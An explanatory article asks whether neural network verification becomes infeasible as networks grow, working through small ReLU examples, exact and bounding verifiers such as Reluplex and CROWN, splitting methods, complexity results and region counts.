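# Does the Verifiability of Neural Networks Decline with Size?

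## The belief that only small networks can be verified

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that it has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing, by contrast, checks only the inputs that somebody tries. Programs called verifiers take a trained network and a precisely written property, and return a proof, an input that breaks the property, or no answer. Demand for such proofs comes mostly from fields where even a rare error can have serious consequences, such as avionics, vehicle control and medical diagnosis.

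A common belief is that programs for verifying neural networks work on small networks and fail on large ones. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) write that verifiers can certify small networks, but beyond roughly ten million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) they run out of time or give answers too coarse to use. That leaves all current large language models "effectively unverifiable". The ten million figure is a rule of thumb, given among the open problems in a survey of malicious structures hidden in networks, and elsewhere in the survey the figure is tens of millions. Childress, Collyer and Knapp also complain that public challenge suites rarely include models above 100 million parameters, so nobody tracks or rewards progress at that scale, although the field's annual competition has used one network of 138 million.

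The belief is close to a consensus for language models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that sound verification of such models is "generally considered infeasible due to model scale", but disputes this view and presents its own verifier. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also lists poor scalability and heavy computational demands among the limits of formal verification, though it notes that later tools have extended the first methods to larger networks. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a statement of research priorities, concludes that present techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

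Papers give different reasons for this belief, however. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on the filters that screen language models for harmful requests, cites the amount of computation exact solvers need for deep transformers, the architecture behind those models. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites the number of simple switching units inside a network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) cites the number of possible inputs. A model that reads up to *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of *V* can receive on the order of *V*ⁿ different texts. With 50,000 tokens and a length of ten, that is about 10⁴⁷. A verifier that can only feed texts in and read answers out must, in the worst case, try a number of texts proportional to that total, unless the set of texts has a structure it can reason about as a whole.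 This argument doesn't depend on the parameter count, so a toy model with the same vocabulary and length limit would be just as hard to verify this way.

"Too large" can mean too many parameters, layers, switching units or inputs. A very small network is enough to show how these differ.

### A classifier with thirteen parameters

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and each number a layer outputs belongs to one neuron. In most networks that people verify, the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

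Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three ReLUs:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂) − ReLU(−*x*₂)

The last two terms always add up to *x*₂, and the first term adds *x*₁ − *x*₂ whenever *x*₁ is the larger input. The output is therefore always the larger of the two inputs. Now suppose the inputs are readings from two sensors, and a device sounds an alarm when *y* is above 1. The network is then a classifier with two answers, "alarm" and "no alarm".

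A specification is the property to prove, written as a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. For a network *f*, a set of allowed inputs *X* and a condition *ψ*, the claim is that *ψ*(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verifiers in practice search for a counterexample, which is an allowed input on which the condition fails. If a verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

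The most studied specification is local robustness, which requires the classifier's answer to stay the same for every input within a given distance of one given input. For example, the device stays silent for the readings (0.5, 0.2). If each reading may move by up to 0.3, the first reaches at most 0.8 and the second 0.5, so *y* never exceeds 0.8 and the property holds. If each may move by up to 0.6, the property fails, and (1.1, 0.2) is a counterexample. The alarm should sound for those readings, so local robustness is desirable only over distances small enough that the correct answer stays the same. Bollig's examples of other specifications include a fairness property, that a loan decision must not depend on sensitive features such as gender, and the equivalence of a large network with a smaller one meant to replace it.

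A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. The sensor network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose a crude verifier works out the range of each ReLU separately, with each reading free to move by 0.3. The first ReLU can reach 0.9, the second can reach 0.5, and the third, which the formula subtracts, can be as low as 0. The verifier concludes that *y* is at most 1.4. This bound is correct, but it is above the threshold of 1, so the verifier has to answer "unknown". The real maximum is 0.8, so the verifier has failed to prove a true property of a network with thirteen parameters.

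A complete algorithm is guaranteed to give an answer only if it has sufficient resources to run to the end, as König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) note in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. Under a deadline, it can finish without an answer, just as an incomplete one can. The ten-million-parameter claim refers to both kinds of failure, since complete verifiers time out and incomplete ones over-approximate.

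### What "size" can mean

"Size" can mean at least six different quantities. The table gives them for the sensor network, with each reading allowed to vary by up to 0.3, and for a padded version of it. The padded version has a thousand extra ReLUs in the same layer, each computing ReLU(*x*₁ + 10). The output adds 500 of them and subtracts the other 500, so they cancel exactly and the padded network gives the same output as the original on every input.

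| Sense of size | What it counts | Sensor network | Padded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Weights and biases | 13 | 4,013 |
| Neurons | Outputs of all layers | 4 | 1,004 |
| Width | Neurons in the widest layer | 3 | 1,003 |
| Depth | Layers, leaving out the inputs | 2 | 2 |
| Input dimension | Input values that may vary | 2 | 2 |
| Unstable neurons | ReLUs that may be on or off | 3 | 3 |

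In the last row, a neuron is unstable if its ReLU can receive both positive and negative values within the allowed input set. A stable ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero over the whole set, so a verifier can replace it exactly with a straight line. An unstable ReLU has a kink inside the set, so the verifier must approximate it or treat its two halves as separate cases. All the padding neurons are stable because *x*₁ + 10 stays far above zero.

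The number of unstable ReLUs depends on both the network and the specification. If the two readings can move by only 0.1, none of the three original ReLUs is unstable any longer. The whole network then reduces to *y* = *x*₁ over that smaller set, and even the crude verifier succeeds. Input dimension also depends on the specification. A property that fixes one reading and varies the other has an input dimension of one, regardless of how many inputs the network accepts.

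These quantities can also vary separately in real networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested their software on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. It has more than a billion weights, a hundred times the supposed limit, but the same depth as the sensor network. In convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the numbers of inputs and neurons can grow together while the number of parameters stays fixed, because many neurons share the same weights. A filter with nine weights and one bias, applied at every position of an image 28 pixels square, produces 784 neurons. The same ten parameters produce 50,176 neurons on an image 224 pixels square.

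### What "verifiable" can mean

Interpreted most strictly, the belief is about worst-case computing time. Each unstable ReLU is either on or off, so *k* of them allow up to 2ᵏ combinations, and the complete methods in use may have to check a number of cases that grows at that rate. A hundred unstable ReLUs give about 10³⁰ combinations. This is the sense in which *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* says that complete verifiers "do not scale". But the worst case is the hardest problem anyone could construct, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. The sensor network has three unstable ReLUs, which would allow eight combinations, but only three can occur because the second and third ReLUs are never on together, and when *x*₂ is negative the first reading is always the larger.

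Tool builders more often ask what share of instances a verifier settles. An instance is one network, one specification and one time limit, and a verifier settles it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. König and colleagues count the instances each verifier settles on 79 image classifiers and record running time separately. The share depends on the verifier and the choice of instances as well as on the networks. A longer time limit or a faster machine can raise it without any change to the networks.

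Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust within a stated distance. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, and a verifier proves robustness on 55 of those 90, finds counterexamples on 30 and runs out of time on 5. The verifier has settled 94 percent of the 90 images, but the certified accuracy is 55 percent. Most of the shortfall comes from the network, which misclassifies 10 images and changes its answer within the stated distance on another 30.

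Certified accuracy also keeps a network from scoring well just because it ignores its input. A network that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust, and if the weights in its last layer are all zero, this is trivial to prove even with a trillion parameters in the earlier layers. Its certified accuracy, however, is only the proportion of cats in the test set.

### Three forms of the question

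Does proving the same property take more time and memory on a larger network? The requirements might grow linearly with the network's width, quadratically with it, or exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Linear growth can be met with proportionally more computing resources, but exponential growth would eventually exceed whatever resources are available.

With the distance and the time limit fixed, verifiers may also prove fewer properties as networks grow. The success rate alone doesn't show why. The verifier may fail to prove true properties, which better methods could fix. Or the properties may be false, in which case a better verifier would only find the counterexamples sooner, and making the properties hold would require training the network differently.

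Finally, the guarantees for larger networks may be weaker. A proof about a very large network can succeed because it covers a tiny distance, lets only a few inputs vary, or bounds a probability for one prompt when a user would want certainty about all prompts. But size need not be the cause. Bollig gives a second network with the same layout as the sensor network and the same number of parameters, thirteen, but different weights. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9), and 92.79 for (4, 93), each close to the larger input but slightly off. The sensor network has a complete specification that holds for every pair of numbers and can be proved in two lines. For the second network, the most one could hope to prove of this kind is that the error stays below some margin over some range.

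## How a verifier proves a property, and which costs grow

The method determines how quickly the computation needed for a proof grows. Exact methods turn the network into a system of constraints and search for a counterexample that satisfies them. Bounding methods calculate a range guaranteed to contain the output. This is much faster, but the range may be too wide to prove the property. Most current verifiers start with bounds and, if the bounds are too loose, divide the problem into cases.

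A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how these methods work. Its input *x* can take any value from −1 to 1, and it computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Both ReLUs are unstable. For any *x*, one returns |*x*| and the other returns zero, so *y* = |*x*|. Therefore *y* is never more than 1, and *y* + 0.5*x* is never negative. A verifier has to establish both facts from the weights alone.

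### Exact encodings

A counterexample to the claim that *y* + 0.5*x* is never negative would be a set of numbers that satisfies all of these constraints at once:

−1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1, *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, *y* + 0.5*x* < 0

Satisfiability solvers are programs that find such numbers or show that none exist. All the constraints except the two ReLUs are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, solves systems of linear constraints efficiently. Splitting every ReLU into "on" and "off" cases would make all the constraints linear, but in the worst case the number of systems to solve would grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

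*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method to put off this splitting for as long as possible. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU constraint. In the paper's example, the algorithm checks whether the same two-ReLU network can give an output between 0.5 and 1 for an input between 0 and 1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so the algorithm raises *y* to 0.5, and then raises *h*₁ to 0.5 so that the sum is right again. Now *h*₁ doesn't match the input of its own ReLU, which is still 0, so the algorithm raises that input to 0.5 and *x* along with it. Finally, it lowers the other ReLU's input to −0.5, which is consistent with an output of 0. Every constraint now holds at *x* = 0.5, and the algorithm has not split the problem.

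The algorithm can often avoid splitting a ReLU, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks, also notes. Katz and colleagues set their program to split a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons, and the team found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others as on or off.

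"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. One property concerned the network's output when another aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, averaging 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits per network, and timed out on the other four. A property about an aircraft directly ahead took an average of five minutes and 570 splits per network. Size cannot explain the difference, because the networks are all the same size.

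General-purpose solvers did worse. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, the commercial solver Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. According to its logs, it was fast whenever it could avoid splitting. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. However, it used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not fully guarantee soundness. They also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so they expected poor performance in the worst case.

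Another exact method is mixed-integer programming, which solves linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable ReLU a switch *a*. For a ReLU with input *z* between *l* and *u*, where *l* is negative and *u* is positive, the output *h* must satisfy

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *u*·*a*, *h* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *a*), *a* = 0 or 1

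If *a* is 0, the third constraint forces *h* down to 0. If *a* is 1, the second and fourth together force *h* to equal *z*. In the example, *l* is −1 and *u* is 1 for both ReLUs, so the encoding needs two switches.

A stable ReLU needs no switch, so values of *l* and *u* that show more ReLUs are stable make the problem smaller. Tjeng and colleagues calculate rough values quickly, then spend more time only on neurons that might still be unstable. The values also depend on the specification. In one experiment, they calculated *l* and *u* for all valid images instead of only for images close to the test image. The average time to solve the problem rose from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds, although the network and the property were the same.

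### Interval and linear bounds

The quickest way to bound a network is to calculate a lowest and highest value for each neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose a layer computes *W**x* + *b*, and its inputs lie between *l* and *u*. Its outputs then lie between

lower limit = *W*⁺*l* + *W*⁻*u* + *b*

upper limit = *W*⁺*u* + *W*⁻*l* + *b*

Here *W*⁺ keeps only the positive weights and *W*⁻ only the negative ones, and each replaces the rest with zeros. The lower limit pairs each positive weight with the lowest value of its input and each negative weight with the highest. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

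In the example, *x* and −*x* both lie between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but twice the true maximum. The two ReLUs cannot both return 1, because *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The bound misses this because the intervals omit the fact that both ReLUs depend on *x*. Such errors tend to build up from layer to layer.

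Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that preserves much of this information. It bounds each neuron with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input *z* between *l* and *u*, the bounds are

*αz* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), with *α* between 0 and 1

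The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower bound is a line through the origin, and it stays on or below the graph for any slope *α* from 0 to 1. With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, the upper line is (*z* + 1)/2. Adding the upper lines for the two ReLUs gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1

The two terms in *x* cancel, which proves that *y* is never more than 1.

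In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs are left. The result is a linear function that is never greater than the output. If each input may move by up to *ε*, the minimum of this function is its value at the starting point minus *ε* times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The upper and lower lines depend on *l* and *u* for each hidden neuron, so CROWN must first run the same procedure for each earlier layer.

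### Choosing the slopes

The claim that *y* + 0.5*x* is never negative needs a lower bound. The lower lines for the two ReLUs are *α*₁*x* and −*α*₂*x*, which gives

*y* + 0.5*x* ≥ (*α*₁ − *α*₂ + 0.5)*x*

If both slopes are 0, the right-hand side is 0.5*x*, which falls to −0.5 when *x* is −1, so the verifier fails to prove a true claim. Zhang and colleagues use a rule that sets the slope to 1 if *u* is at least as large as the absolute value of *l*, and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example, the rule sets both slopes to 1, and the bound is again −0.5. But if *α*₁ is 0 and *α*₂ is 0.5, the coefficient of *x* is 0, so the lower bound is 0 and the verifier proves the claim. The best slopes depend on the property, so a rule that sets each slope from that neuron's range alone can fail to find them.

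A later method, *α*-CROWN, searches for better slopes automatically by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes each slope a little in whichever direction raises the lower bound (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Beta-CROWN*). In the example, if both slopes start at 0, the bound improves as *α*₂ rises and reaches zero when *α*₂ is 0.5. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early may leave a property unproved but cannot produce a false proof.

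### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes cannot close every gap. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies a large class of methods, including CROWN, that replace each ReLU separately with a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The smallest such region around an unstable ReLU is a triangle. Two of its sides follow the ReLU's graph, and the third is the upper line. The paper shows that no method in this class can give a better bound than one that uses the full triangle for every neuron.

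The example network is too simple to show the problem, but a network with two inputs is enough. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each vary between −1 and 1, and let

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The largest possible value of *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 2. The input of each ReLU ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2)/2 and (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2)/2. Their sum is *x*₁ + 2, which gives an upper bound of 3. At *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, for example, the triangles allow each ReLU to return 1.5, but each returns 1. Changing the slopes doesn't lower this bound, because they affect only the lower lines.

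Salman and colleagues measured how much this limit matters in practice by solving the triangle version of the problem exactly. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a large cluster. They used classifiers for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Some had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, in which a network learns from counterexamples that an attack program finds. For both kinds, the attack found counterexamples at distances 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the triangle version could prove safe.

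The gap was large even for a network with only 200 ReLUs. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack caused errors on 16 percent of the test images. An exact solver with an hour per image failed to prove robustness for 34 percent, and the best possible triangle relaxation failed for 62 percent. The gap was much smaller for another network with the same layout that had certified training, which makes robustness easier to prove. The exact solver settled every image and found that the network could be made to misclassify 14.5 percent, while the relaxation failed to prove robustness for 17.2 percent. The barrier's effect therefore depends heavily on training, even among networks of the same size.

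### Splitting into cases

Splitting a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases removes the triangle, because the ReLU is linear in each case. In the one-input example, a split at *x* = 0 determines whether each ReLU is on or off. Then *y* + 0.5*x* equals 1.5*x* when *x* is positive or zero, and −0.5*x* when *x* is negative. Neither value can be negative, so the verifier proves the claim without choosing any slopes.

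Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search through a tree. The root is the original problem, and each branch fixes one more ReLU as on or off. At each node, the verifier recalculates the bounds. If the bounds prove the property for that case, the verifier drops the case and everything below it. If it finds a counterexample, the search ends. Otherwise, it chooses another ReLU to split. Once every unstable ReLU is fixed, the network is linear in each remaining case, so the method is complete.

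The bounds have to take each split into account. This is easy in the example, where the split shortens the range of *x*. But in a deep network, a split requires some hidden neuron's input to be positive, which usually doesn't correspond to a simple range for the network's inputs. Earlier verifiers handled this by solving a linear program for every case, which is slow and hard to do on graphics processors (GPUs).

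The method that Wang and colleagues introduced, *β*-CROWN, adds a penalty term to the bound instead. In the half of the example where *x* ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns *x* and the second returns at least 0, so *y* + 0.5*x* ≥ 1.5*x*. A bounding pass that still lets *x* range from −1 to 1 would give −1.5. But *x* is not negative in this half, so subtracting *βx* for any *β* ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side. This gives another valid bound:

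*y* + 0.5*x* ≥ (1.5 − *β*)*x*

With *β* = 1.5, the bound is 0 for every *x* from −1 to 1, which proves this half. The verifier uses gradient ascent to find good values for both *β* and the slopes.

This makes each case much faster to check. On a set of 100 properties of an image classifier, with a one-hour limit for each, an older verifier that solved linear programs checked about 1,000 cases per property on average and timed out on 36 percent of the properties. With the same rule for choosing which ReLU to split, *β*-CROWN checked about 510,000 cases per property in a tenth of the average time and timed out on 6 percent. On a deeper network in the same benchmark, it needed only about 200 cases and six seconds per property on average. A deeper network therefore doesn't always require more cases, though this doesn't show that deeper networks are easier to verify, because each property had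 its own allowed distance.

A verifier can also reuse what it has found about impossible cases. In the one-input example, *x* and −*x* cannot both be positive, so any case that requires both is empty. A program by Elsaleh and colleagues records such combinations and reuses them for later questions about the same network. A combination that is impossible for all inputs within some distance is also impossible within any smaller distance. Adding this program to the verifier Marabou made it up to 1.9 times faster on sequences of related questions.

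### Bounds on several neurons at once

The other way past the convex relaxation barrier is to bound several neurons together. In the two-input example, every allowed input satisfies

*h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ *x*₁ + 1

The right-hand side is at most 2, so this one constraint proves the true maximum without splitting. It also rules out the impossible case in which both ReLUs return 1.5. Verifiers such as kPoly and PRIMA calculate constraints like this for groups of neurons.

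Wang and colleagues compared these approaches on a small convolutional classifier for handwritten digits. Linear bounds with a fixed rule for the slopes gave a certified accuracy of 15.8 percent. kPoly and PRIMA, which bound several neurons at once, reached 34.7 and 59.8 percent. *β*-CROWN, which uses splitting, reached 72.7 percent in about seven seconds per image. An attack showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2 percent. The network was therefore robust on almost three quarters of the images, and the much lower scores were due to limits of the verifiers. Verifiers can use even stronger relaxations based on semidefinite programming, a more general form of optimization, but one such verifier needed two to three hours on a GPU for a single property.

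Recent tools combine several of these ideas. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier *α*,*β*-CROWN now uses optimized slopes, split penalties and cutting planes, which are linear constraints that every real input satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. It derives some of these planes from logical relationships that appear during the search. For smaller networks it can also use mixed-integer programming, with *α*-CROWN supplying the limits *l* and *u*. In 2025 its developers added a technique that discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample, which cut total running time by more than half for some networks used to prove that a control system is stable.

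### What grows with the network

The total running time depends on how long each bounding pass takes and how many passes the verifier needs. For a network with *m* layers of *n* neurons each, Zhang and colleagues show that one complete CROWN calculation takes time proportional to at most *m*²*n*³. Passing the bounds back through *m* layers takes up to *mn*³ steps, and CROWN repeats this for every layer. Doubling the depth can therefore multiply the time by four, and doubling the width by eight. This growth is steep but manageable, and even in 2018 CROWN could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

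The number of passes can grow much faster, since each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases. How often this happens is an empirical question. Tjeng and colleagues compared solving times for several digit classifiers, with each pixel free to change by up to 0.1:

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Wrong digits ruled out early, average | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
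| Two hidden layers | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer | Certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| Small convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same design, but the adversarially trained one has more than four times as many unstable ReLUs and took almost 40 times as long to verify. The network with 48,064 ReLUs was faster to verify than both the adversarially trained convolutional network and the one with only 500 ReLUs. The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully explain the verification times, since the networks with 298 and 312 of them had very different times. Tjeng and colleagues also point to the number of wrong answers that the bounds can rule out before the search begins,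 which was zero for the slowest network.

They also tested a larger network, with 107,496 ReLUs, on small color photographs. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 percent of the images. But the network misclassified 73 percent of the unaltered images, so this result is stronger evidence about computing time than about useful guarantees.

Memory is a separate limit. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested whether a verifier could divide a network between two GPUs, as developers already do when training large models. Their largest test used the network with one very wide hidden layer and more than a billion weights. One CROWN pass over a batch of 2,048 inputs needed 26.8 GB on a single GPU. With the weights and intermediate matrices divided between two GPUs, each needed 13.5 GB. The experiment did not measure how many properties the verifier could prove.

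Dividing the calculation in this way made the bounds worse for deeper networks, because the program used simple intervals for some of the hidden layers. The bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly with two layers, but differed by 750 or more with six. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried storing the weights in pieces and reassembling one layer at a time, which left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks.

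But neither technique solves the main memory problem in branch and bound, which comes from the adjustable slopes. The verifier needs slopes for each case it is examining, and the bounds on hidden neurons need separate slopes. Wang and colleagues calculate that the number of slopes could grow with the square of both width and depth. They let neurons in the same layer share slopes, so the number grows linearly with width instead of quadratically.

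Even so, the slopes can take up far more memory than the network. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, the weights took up about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Dividing the weights between two GPUs saved no memory, but reducing the number of cases in each batch from 4,096 to 512 lowered peak memory from 1.5 GB to 0.2 GB. For a larger image classifier, the weights took up 95 MB and the slopes more than 4 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs, which their software doesn't yet do.

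## What the hardness theorems say about size

In branch and bound, each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. A better algorithm might avoid this growth on many networks, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can avoid it on all. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems that either all have efficient algorithms or all lack them.

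"Efficient" here means running in polynomial time, which is time that is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. In verification, the question is whether a counterexample exists. An NP-complete question belongs to NP and is at least as hard as every other question in NP, so an efficient algorithm for exact verification would show that P equals NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it.

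### How a small network encodes a formula

The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues translates problems from logic into verification problems. A 3-SAT formula combines true-or-false variables into clauses of three, for example

(*A* or *B* or *C*) and (not *A* or *B* or not *C*) and (not *B* or *C* or *D*)

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes every clause true. It is a standard NP-complete problem, and translating every formula into a network of similar size shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

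Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give a version that needs only one hidden layer and one output. The network has one input per variable, which can be anything from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Each clause becomes a ReLU that outputs zero if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. For the middle clause above, this is

ReLU(*a* + *c* − *b* − 1)

Each input also has two ReLUs of its own, which compute

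ReLU(½ − *a*) + ReLU(*a* − ½)

This sum is ½ if *a* is 0 or 1, and smaller if *a* is in between. The output is the total of these sums over all the inputs, minus the clause ReLUs.

With four variables, the output can never exceed 2. It reaches 2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Setting *B* and *C* to true and the others to false gives 2. Setting *A* and *C* to true and the others to false makes the middle clause false and gives 1, and setting every input to ½ gives 0. To prove that the output always stays below 2, a verifier would have to prove that no assignment satisfies the formula. The network for this formula needs only 11 ReLUs, and the network for a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses needs 2*n* + *m*.

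Sälzer and Lange also repaired two flaws in the original proof. Katz and colleagues used a different pair of ReLUs to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but their test also accepts ½. They also used the counterexample itself as the proof of a "yes" answer, without showing that it could always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and a linear programming algorithm can find the counterexample in polynomial time.

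A large number of parameters doesn't by itself make exact verification hard. If the number of ReLUs is fixed, an algorithm can try every on-off pattern and solve a linear program for each, so the total time is polynomial in the number of parameters. Twenty ReLUs give about a million patterns, regardless of how many weights feed into them. Sälzer and Lange show that when the number of ReLUs isn't fixed, the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even if every weight and bias is one of just three numbers.

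### Smaller distances

Local robustness concerns only inputs close to a given one, and for the sensor network a smaller distance made every ReLU stable. In the worst case this doesn't help. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, encode a problem about graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Each edge has a positive or negative weight, and the question is whether some division of the nodes into two groups gives a positive total weight for the edges between the groups. The network has one input per node and adds up

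weight × (ReLU(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) + ReLU(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ))

over all the edges. If one group's inputs are 1 and the other's are 0, the output is the total weight between the groups. The output can be positive only if some division has a positive total.

If an input gives a positive output, halving all its values halves the output, which is still positive. Repeated halving brings this counterexample arbitrarily close to zero. Every ReLU in this network switches at zero, so all of them remain unstable at any distance from zero. The problem is therefore NP-hard for any set of allowed inputs that contains a small ball, and for any threshold on the output.

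### Approximate answers

Even approximating a network's robust radius can be hard. The robust radius around an input is the distance to the nearest counterexample. A verifier that cannot calculate it exactly could still return a smaller distance and prove that no counterexample lies within it. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that the true radius is less than about ln *n* times the distance it returns, where *n* is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln *n* is about 9.2, but the theorem describes how the ratio must grow in the worst case and doesn't set a limit for a network of a particular size. It also applies only when distance means the sum of the absolute changes to the input's values.

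The same paper introduced two fast methods that calculate proven distances without guaranteeing any approximation ratio. On small networks, they ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex and proved distances that were a third to a half of the exact radii it found. They handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the bounds will always be close, but they can still be close on the networks people use. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that incomplete verifiers give up the guarantee of an answer in exchange for polynomial-time approximations.

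### Counting linear regions

For a network with few inputs, the figure of 2ᵏ on-off patterns can be a huge overestimate. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on or off at a flat boundary, which is a line if two inputs vary and a plane if three do. These boundaries divide the space of inputs into regions, and the network is linear within each region. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns of three ReLUs never occurs. In general, *n* boundaries in *d* dimensions create at most

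C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

regions, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For a fixed *d*, this grows roughly as *n* to the power *d*.

With 300 ReLUs and five inputs, the last term is 19.6 billion and the whole sum is 19.9 billion, or about 2 × 10¹⁰. A computer that solved a thousand linear programs per second could check that many regions in about 230 days, and several computers could share the work. The number of on-off patterns is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than any computer could check.

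The table gives the maximum number of regions for one hidden layer of 300 or 600 ReLUs. The last row corresponds to a 28×28-pixel image in which every pixel may vary.

| Input dimension | 300 ReLUs | 600 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45,151 | 180,301 |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 6.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| 784 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |

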